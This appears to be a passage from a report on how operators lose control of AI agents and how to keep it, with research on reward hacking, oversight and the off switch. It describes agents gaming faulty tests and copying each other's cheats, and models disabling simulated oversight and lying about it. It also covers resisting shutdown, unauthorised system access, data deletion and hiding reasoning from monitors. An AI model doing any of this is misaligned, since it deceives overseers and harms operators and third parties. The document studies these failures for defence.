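An operator has lost control when it lacks, even if only for minutes, an ability it needs to prevent harm it would not accept. Few businesses need all four abilities all the time. A shop that can refund every customer it overcharged can get by with checking its prices once a week, but a company whose agent sends legal letters has to catch a bad one before it goes out.

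The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, a business hasn't lost control if its cloud provider can still cut the system off, or if the business regains control within the hour, however much money it loses in the meantime. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers this definition because it reserves emergency planning for catastrophes.

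Other definitions have a lower threshold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". That covers correcting and stopping a system, but not seeing what it does or undoing its effects. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that in aviation the term can simply mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. They propose grading AI incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain, from a "deviation" that is fairly easy to contain up to human extinction. A low threshold suits an operator better, because a brief loss of control can still ruin a company even if it harms no one else.

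### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost control of its trading software and lost more than $460 million. The cause was an ordinary software bug rather than a badly chosen objective. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

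Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg needed to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so that server would now run Power Peg without a working counter.

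The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when a Knight system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

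Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. Its technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

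More people watching the screen would hardly have helped. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, so only an automatic cut-off could have acted in time. Knight already had one for some of one trading group's strategies but had not connected one to this account. Speed doesn't explain the whole failure, though, because Knight missed its best chance to prevent the damage in the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market.

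### False reports and costly off switches

An operator with plenty of time can still fail to act if its information is wrong or goes unread. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went undetected for months. Delay also makes the effects harder to undo. A DevOps engineer quoted by TechTarget warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it, leaving the operator to undo a chain of changes. People can also build on a wrong decision in this way, as Knight's technicians did.

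Some operators can see the problem and have a working off switch, but switching the system off would be too disruptive. Suppose an agent answers 2,000 support tickets a day, and the company has kept only enough staff to answer 200. The manager discovers the agent is mishandling 5% of them, or 100 a day. Switching it off would leave 1,800 customers a day without an answer, so the manager will probably leave it running while someone looks for a fix. If the company had kept enough staff to answer every ticket, the manager would have switched the agent off right away.

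*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as a form of losing it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats over-reliance separately and focuses on systems that themselves undermine control. But handing work to software doesn't amount to losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For the support desk, the replacement might be an outside call centre under contract, and the manager could test this option by switching the agent off for a day.

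### How cheating spread among agents

Responsibility can also be shared so widely that nobody acts. Knight's 97 emails went to a group, and no one in it acted on them. When many agents share their work, an operator may not find one whose removal would solve the problem.

Vaid's experiments on contagious cheating show how an operator can lose control. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer the test expected. Software then labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted and, in the team experiments, placed it in a file that teammates could read.

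Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which accurately said that the company accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

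Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the rate sharply in three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. An operator's choice of model may therefore matter more than how the operator organises the team.

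Correcting the record afterwards worked only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, a second agent reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Early warnings worked better. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of its teammates cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

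Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the 64 honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depends on the task.

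An operator who removed the planted cheater after a few rounds would have left its copies in place. Restarting with a fresh agent may work better. One given only its predecessor's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. The gap was much wider when the same agent carried on in one conversation. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can infer little from the rates about how often this happens in real companies.

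### Competitors who skip the checks

A business may know how to keep control and still give it up because its competitors have. Suppose a firm pays 2 euros to have a person check each order its agent places, and skipping the check causes 3 euros of harm on average. If the firm bears only 1 euro of that harm and its customers bear the rest, skipping the check saves the firm 1 euro per order but leaves the firm and its customers 1 euro worse off overall. A competitor that skips the check can then undercut a firm that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on what a system may access.

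This pressure is weaker when one rule binds every competitor, because the rule removes the advantage of skipping a safeguard. Somebody still has to check that the safeguard works. When Knight's router failed, the SEC already required all brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have automatic risk controls. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied, but the review never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

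### Systems that work against correction

Only one way of losing control requires something like a will to resist, and that is when the system itself acts to prevent people from correcting or stopping it. "Will" here means behaviour that reliably has this effect, and it need not imply consciousness. Knight's router did not resist anyone, and a company can become dependent on software, or lose to a careless competitor, without any resistance from the software.

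Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation favours such behaviour. Any control that limits a system's freedom rules out some high-scoring actions, so a system that evades the control can score higher. This is a form of the instrumental-goal argument and has the same weaknesses.

There is also some direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Because that instruction encourages such behaviour, the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do in ordinary use. Rudaw reports that a scientific panel advising the United Nations found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

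The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to escape human control. In July, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for several days. They were trying to pass a test rather than escape their operator, but the report's judgement about how long agents can work on their own is out of date.

### The production web

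Some researchers worry that competition could take control away from people in general, even if each business made sensible decisions. The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrated this with a fictional "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

In the story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and robotics, until they can operate without outside help. They sell people plenty of cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content, and regulators can't follow the transactions. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The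 companies keep using up land, water and other resources until people can't survive.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them, no matter who is in front. Similarly, if a regulator fixed or closed one company in the web, another could take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safer.

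The story has an important gap. If each company's software really served its shareholders, it should keep paying them and warn them of the danger, since they need food and water too. One answer is that regular consultation slows a company down, so a board might tell its software to consult it monthly instead of daily, then yearly, because competitors had already done so. Each step would look reasonable. This is a believable way for a board to lose touch with its company, but it is less convincing as a route to extinction, because shareholders who were running out of water would have an overwhelming reason to agree on a halt.

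### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on a closed network of companies. It claims that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people's work. If AI replaces most of that work, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker.

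In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If companies paid for software instead of workers, most households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. People might remain comfortable but lose influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford land and energy that automated businesses could use more profitably.

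Every system in this account could be doing exactly what its operator asked, so better objectives for individual products would not be enough to prevent the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### Can owners, customers and courts still intervene?

The main objection to both arguments is that people would keep the power to step in even when software runs a company. Shareholders can replace the board, customers can buy elsewhere, and courts can order the company to stop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. A serious accident might instead provoke a public reaction that slows the technology down.

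Critch replies, as do Kulveit and colleagues, that each of these powers depends on something automation could take away. Shareholders need to understand what the company is doing, customers need an income, and courts need evidence of harm. In Critch's story, competition law judges companies mainly by their effect on consumers, and courts can't find any harm because the goods are so cheap. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make the law too complicated for people to use without AI.

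They also doubt that institutions would keep one another in check, since each can be used to weaken the others, as when companies lobby governments. Using one institution to repair another can also shift the problem. If the state supported people who had lost their wages, they would have money but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

For now the objection seems stronger, because most companies still depend on human workers and customers, and a legal right to close a business usually works. The replies do show that a right to intervene is little use without the information to use it and a tolerable alternative, as with the manager with 1,800 unanswered tickets. Researchers could measure whether whole economies are moving in that direction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money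 those systems spend without supervision.

### Four cases compared

None of the following cases meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because people could regain control and the losses from doing so were bearable. Three of them do meet the lower standard that matters to an operator.

| Case | See | Correct | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router | Partly: staff saw the positions but not the cause | No: the attempted repair made things worse | Not for 45 minutes | No |
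| PocketOS's coding agent | Only afterwards | Yes, by withdrawing its access | No: the deletion took nine seconds | Not for two days |
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Partly: staff had alerts but did not know about the attack | Not at first: the agents were back within days | Yes, but staff let the test continue | Partly |
| Facebook's interactions metric | Yes, through its own research | Yes, but the company put off some changes | Yes, at a likely cost in engagement | Unclear |

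Knight eventually stopped its router but could not recover the money it had lost. PocketOS recovered its deleted data, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday without their bookings. OpenAI regained control of its own systems and removed the accounts its agents had created, but it could not reverse the exposure of Hugging Face's data. Facebook could see what its formula was doing, correct it and stop it throughout, but was slow to act because doing so could hurt its metric. It could change the formula's weights at any time, but it had no similar way to make political parties give up the angrier style they had learned from it.

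## Can the objective be specified better?

It is better to get an objective right before people adapt to it, as political parties adapted to Facebook's. Possible improvements range from adding a sentence to an agent's instructions, which any operator can do, to training the model differently, which is usually the developer's decision.

### Do warnings against cheating work?

An operator whose agent cheats will probably first tell it not to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test of such instructions on OpenAI's o3, in which the task was to make a training program run faster. The evaluators ran the task 20 times with each wording and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to cheat.

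According to results that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs when the prompt contained no warning. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, as did a longer appeal that mentioned research on Alzheimer's disease. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Each wording was tested in 20 runs, so the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs, and chance could explain most of these differences. Still, none of the warnings came close to solving the problem.

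The model did not seem confused about what people wanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. However, the task was unusually likely to prompt cheating, since o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks.

Later tests are more encouraging. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. Its loosest instructions were just to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, though one version added that the model should pass every test. The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles with no warning, with a plain rule against looking up the answer, or with a list of forbidden actions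 and a threat of automatic failure.

| Test | Little or no guidance | Strictest warning |
|---|---|---|
| METR: o3, one task | 80% | 70% to 95%, depending on wording |
| *ImpossibleBench*: GPT-5, short programming problems | over 85% | 1% |
| *ImpossibleBench*: o3, short programming problems | over 85% | 33% |
| *ImpossibleBench*: GPT-5, real software projects | 66% | 54% |
| *ImpossibleBench*: Claude Opus 4.1, real software projects | 55% | 50% |
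| Kouremetis and colleagues: average of 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |

A warning probably helps most when it resolves a real ambiguity in the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, models had to follow a specification and also pass tests that contradicted it, and the strictest wording made clear which took priority. Similarly, nearly all the cheating that Kouremetis and colleagues found without a warning consisted of searching the web for published solutions, which the instructions didn't forbid and some people wouldn't call cheating. In METR's test, o3 apparently already knew what its user wanted, so the warning gave it no new information.

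Even the strictest warning in *Every Model Cheats* did not stop all the cheating. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 cases to 25, but attempts to read the answer from the test's own files rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this only after the warning. In seven cases the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from cheating on 65% of puzzles to none, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17%. Each model tried each puzzle only once per wording, so small differences between models mean little, but an operator can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

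The warnings had no obvious downside. The share of puzzles that models solved honestly rose from 26% without a warning to 34% with the strictest one, presumably because some models that would have looked up the answer worked it out instead.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested warnings in settings closer to office work. In one, an agent short of its quarterly sales quota could meet it by recording invalid sales. Telling agents not to do this nearly eliminated it. In the programming tasks, banning the specific trick helped much less. The researchers note that they knew which trick to forbid, whereas a real operator can't list every trick in advance. Specific prohibitions also reduced dishonesty without ending it in the study of delegated cheating. A prohibition can also backfire, as when the small pricing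 model charged customers more after a ban on collusion.

Giving an agent an acceptable way to fail can work better than forbidding it to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models could end a task by flagging it for a person. On real software projects, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had agents fill in a file of answers to several tasks, one of which had a blank description. When they told the agents to skip anything they could not do, the share that invented an answer fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. Operators who tell agents to stop and report tasks they can't do should make sure someone reads the reports.

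Instructions may also become less effective during a long job. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt worked well on a mid-sized Qwen model. But they expect this to work less well when software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation, or when several agents receive conflicting instructions.

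### Adding a second measure

When one number can't capture the intended goal, an operator can add others. A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse while the operator improves the main one. In the support desk example, the software has 10 units of effort to allocate and maximises speed, while the true value is √speed + √quality. If the operator requires at least 4 units of quality, the software puts the other 6 into speed, and the true value is 4.45. The best possible value is 4.47, and without the guardrail the software reaches only 3.16.

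The software will never provide more than 4 units of quality, because any more would reduce its speed, so the company has to choose the guardrail's level well. A guardrail of 1 unit would give a true value of only 4.00, no better than the desk achieved before optimisation. The theorem on omitted attributes still applies to anything that neither measure covers, such as customers' privacy.

Companies usually check guardrails in online experiments, which give a new version of a product to a random group of customers while another group keeps the old one. These experiments can easily miss serious harm. Suppose 5% of customers normally cancel each month, and the new version raises this to 6%, a fifth more cancellations. With 2,000 customers in each group, the expected difference is about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), short of the 2 standard errors or so that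 analysts commonly look for. The company would probably conclude that cancellations had not changed. With 20,000 in each group, the expected difference would be more than four standard errors, and the analysts would almost certainly notice it.

Some harm takes months to appear, so a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year. This helps only if the company compares the groups on something other than the objective. In the video app, the ranker that changed users' tastes was behind on clicks after one round and well ahead after ten, so a longer experiment judged by clicks would make the company more likely to choose that ranker.

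User surveys can provide the outside measure, as long as the company also surveys the control group to learn what similar people want when the new ranker hasn't influenced them. If the two groups' tastes have diverged, the company can investigate whether users would welcome the change.

An agent rated by customer surveys can manipulate its score by choosing who receives one. In another test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often after talking to an angry customer than after a friendly one. A company can prevent such omissions by having separate software send the survey.

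Facebook's user surveys provided a second measure, but the company gave it too little weight. It would not accept a large loss of interactions in return for a better feed, so interactions were in effect the guardrail. A guardrail protects users only if somebody has the authority and the will to block a launch that breaches it.

### Optimising less

If the trouble comes from optimising a proxy too far, a developer can stop training earlier. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a stopping rule that requires someone to first set a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ. Training stops as soon as raising the proxy score further might lower the true reward, given that limit. In the experiments, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. It gave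 up less when the proxy was close to the true reward, so operators who already have a good metric would lose the least by using it.

Developers of language models more often let training continue but penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The model maximises

reward − β × distance from the earlier version

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new model always takes an action to which the earlier one gave probability *p*, the distance is ln(1/*p*). For an action with a probability of one in ten, that is 2.3. For an action with a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8, only six times as much, so a fairly modest increase in reward can outweigh the penalty for doing something extremely unusual.

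Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty will not reliably control an advanced agent if the earlier version only predicts what a trusted person would do. This is partly because a careful predictor never completely rules out strange behaviour, especially in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found some evidence of the problem when they trained a language model. They propose instead forbidding anything the trusted person might not do, which is safer but presumably leaves the agent fewer useful options.

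A quantiliser puts a firmer limit on unusual actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The system starts from a set of ordinary actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top tenth and picks one at random according to the original weights.

This can raise the expected harm at most tenfold. Let *D(a)* be the probability that a person would take action *a*, and *Q(a)* the probability that the system takes it. Discarding nine tenths of the ordinary behaviour makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely, so *Q(a)* ≤ 10 × *D(a)*. If *h(a)* is the harm an action does, and is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all actions:

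Σ *Q(a)* × *h(a)* ≤ 10 × Σ *D(a)* × *h(a)*

The system's expected harm is at most ten times the harm a person would be expected to do. If the system kept only the top 1%, the limit would be a hundred times.

For example, suppose one in every 1,000 replies from a company's support staff is a mistake that costs 10,000 euros, so the average cost is 10 euros a reply. In the worst case, all these mistakes score in the top tenth on the proxy. A quantiliser that samples from that tenth then makes the mistake in one of every 100 replies, at an average cost of 100 euros a reply. A system that maximised the proxy might make the same mistake every time, at a cost of 10,000 euros a reply.

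An operator can get the same limit from an ordinary language model by having it draft ten replies independently and sending the one with the highest score. A harmful reply can be sent only if it is among the ten drafts, so the chance of sending one is at most ten times the chance that a single draft is harmful. A participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem. Choosing from ten drafts helps with this because it needs no special training.

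The limit is useful only if ordinary behaviour is very safe. At 2,000 tickets a day, the staff in the example would make two expensive mistakes, and the quantiliser might make 20. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, but the paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. A company could use its employees' past decisions, but if an insurer's clerks had paid every doubtful claim, software trained on their records would start with the same bad habit.

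Long tasks are a further problem. If an agent filters each of ten steps separately, a harmful combination of steps can become up to ten billion times as likely as in ordinary work, so the filtering gives no protection. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose among whole plans. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that quantilization's guarantee depends on how the proxy is wrong. The guarantee is useful when the proxy overrates bad actions. If the proxy mostly underrates good ones, imitating people or maximising the proxy has a better guarantee.

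Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated environments with a flawed score, and in all three they did better than systems trained to maximise that score. But a quantiliser clearly beat imitation of human players only in the task with a hopping robot. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only environment to which the guarantee applied. An operator that already has good records of human decisions should therefore compare a quantiliser with a system that simply copies those decisions.

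### A system that is unsure what people want

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the system treat its written objective as evidence about the goal rather than as the whole goal. A designer writes an objective with particular situations in mind, so it is strong evidence of what they want in those situations and much weaker evidence of what they want in others.

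Suppose a delivery company writes an objective that rewards short trips and low fuel use, and tests it in a city without pedestrian squares. In the next city, the shortest route crosses one. A literal optimiser would send the van across, since the objective doesn't mention squares. A system that used inverse reward design would infer that the designer would have written the same objective whether or not they minded vans in squares, because the test city had none, and would consider both possibilities. If crossing saves 5 euros when the designer doesn't mind and does 200 euros of damage when they do, a cautious system would send the van round.

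Carey describes the general aim as performing well under every plausible measure of what the designer intended, not only the written one. Someone still has to decide which measures are plausible, and a system that is cautious about everything new will also avoid many harmless things.

Uncertainty about the goal can also give a system a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is designed to satisfy one person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

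Let the action be worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

If the robot waits, a person who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the veto is worth 4.5 to the robot as well as to the person. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting is

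7 × (1 − *e*) − 4.5 × *e* = 7 − 11.5 × *e*

This is more than 2.5 as long as *e* is below 4.5/11.5, or about 39%. A purchasing agent with these beliefs would do better to consult even a rather careless manager.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always decides correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They also prove that a robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait if it thinks the person might decide wrongly.

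One objection is that the robot may stop deferring as it learns. After watching a manager approve thousands of similar orders, a purchasing agent might put the probability that the next one is good at 99%. Acting immediately is then worth 9.75, and waiting for a manager who never makes mistakes is worth 9.9. Asking gains the agent only 0.15, and it becomes worse than acting immediately if the manager errs more than about 1.5% of the time. Few managers are that reliable, so the agent would usually calculate that it should act without asking.

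A system can be right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. They also point out that a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could still lack information the person has. For example, a manager may have heard this morning that a supplier is bankrupt. A well-designed purchasing agent should therefore remain somewhat unsure whether any particular order is good, however well it knows the manager's preferences.

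This reply is convincing when the agent's confidence is justified. But if none of the goals it considers possible is the right one, more evidence may only make it confident in a wrong goal, which is when the operator most needs the switch. Designers can't solve this just by making the agent very uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance they need to find, since a robot that is too unsure of what people want is too inefficient to be useful. Operators should treat deference as an extra safeguard and keep an off switch that the agent can't reach, such as a way to cancel its company card.

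Today's language models don't calculate in this way, and training has not given them an explicit list of possible goals with probabilities. A model that flags a task for a person behaves somewhat like the robot that waits, but it may flag the task only because its instructions offer that option.

### Training against cheating

Instructions have to counteract habits that a model picked up in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason through problems. This training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in non-programming settings and 301% in programming settings.

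Developers can make the training tasks harder to game. In Thaman's benchmark, Kouremetis and colleagues report, securing the test environment removed about seven in eight exploits. *ImpossibleBench* compared two precautions. Hiding the tests from the model cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but it made the model worse at honest tasks because the model could no longer check its work. Letting the model read the tests but not change them preserved its honest performance and stopped Claude models from editing the tests, which was their most common trick. Other models could still write a program that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. An operator can take similar precautions, for example by not telling a support agent which tickets the human checkers will sample.

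More capable models may find ways round these precautions. Rogero describes how the Chinese team behind the Qwen models blocked certain commands for fetching code from GitHub, and the team's agents then tried others. Developers therefore have to keep closing loopholes.

Punishing a model for cheating is riskier than closing the loophole. If a monitor catches only open cheating and the developer penalises what it finds, subtle cheating becomes the only kind that still earns a reward. METR warns that penalties can teach models to evade the monitor, and recommends using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then repairing them. Rogero adds that when developers reward models for reasoning that looks innocent, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and go on cheating.

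Researchers have also tried to limit how training changes a model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that a model's parameters move in a different direction when it learns to cheat than when it learns honestly. They restricted training to directions taken from clean runs. In mathematical tasks, this delayed cheating and better preserved the model's performance, though the delay might not be enough if training continues longer.

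Meek and colleagues intervened while the model was running and left its training unchanged. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies cheating, and reduced that activity whenever it rose above a threshold. Cheating fell significantly without a comparable loss of ability, and patterns taken from programming tasks also worked in other kinds of tasks. An operator needs access to a model's internals to do this, which rules out most models that companies rent.

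Leaving the model unchanged and optimising its instructions suits operators better. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used software that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to earn a higher reward. When the reward had a loophole, the optimised prompts described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and kept the legitimate gains. A person still has to recognise which passages describe cheating, and at the support desk, "close the ticket once you have sent a link" could look like a sensible efficiency rule.

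In inoculation prompting, the developer gives the model permission to cheat during training, which is almost the opposite of a warning. The model then has no reason to hide what it does, so the developer can see where the scoring program is weak. The operator's instructions later leave this permission out.

The method reduced wider misconduct in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't remove the cheating from training, so the developer relies on the model to behave differently once the permission is gone. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, as evidence of gaps. According to its subtitle, common interventions can hide misconduct "behind contextual triggers", meaning that a model may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in its situation resembles its training.

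An operator could supply such a trigger by accident. A hurried manager could easily write "Do whatever it takes to get the tests to pass", which is close to the permission a developer might have used in training. Developers rarely tell customers which permissions they used, but an operator can give an agent a few impossible tasks, once with its normal instructions and once with a careless sentence like this, and compare how often it cheats.

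## Does human oversight catch and stop failures?

People can oversee an optimisation system by approving each action in advance, watching the system work and stepping in when something looks wrong, or reviewing its actions afterwards. A manager overseeing the purchasing agent could sign off every order, follow the orders on a screen with a button to halt them, or read through the week's purchases on Friday.

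Approval works only if a manager reads the order before approving it. Supervision works only if someone has time to intervene, and nobody did in the nine seconds an agent took to delete PocketOS's data. Review afterwards can't prevent an action, so it suits actions a company can reverse, such as an order it can still cancel.

UK financial firms mostly keep people involved in decisions when they use AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% let them act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. While 94% of the firms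 had company-wide AI policies or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

### How well do people correct an algorithm?

A human reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a lender's scoring software decides 90 of 100 applications correctly, and a loan officer can override it. The officer fixes 5 of the 10 wrong decisions but also reverses 9 of the 90 right ones, which leaves the lender with 86 correct decisions. An officer who catches half the errors improves on the software only if they override fewer than 1 in 18 of its correct decisions.

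*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research, which suggests that people mostly can't do this. People often followed wrong outputs and overrode right ones, and explaining the output to them did not reliably help. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to software "automation bias", and the EU's AI Act mentions it in its article on human oversight.

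Green argues that requiring human review can do harm, because it gives an agency false confidence to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and its vendor avoid responsibility when the algorithm goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that reviewers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to get through. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A business could get such evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch.

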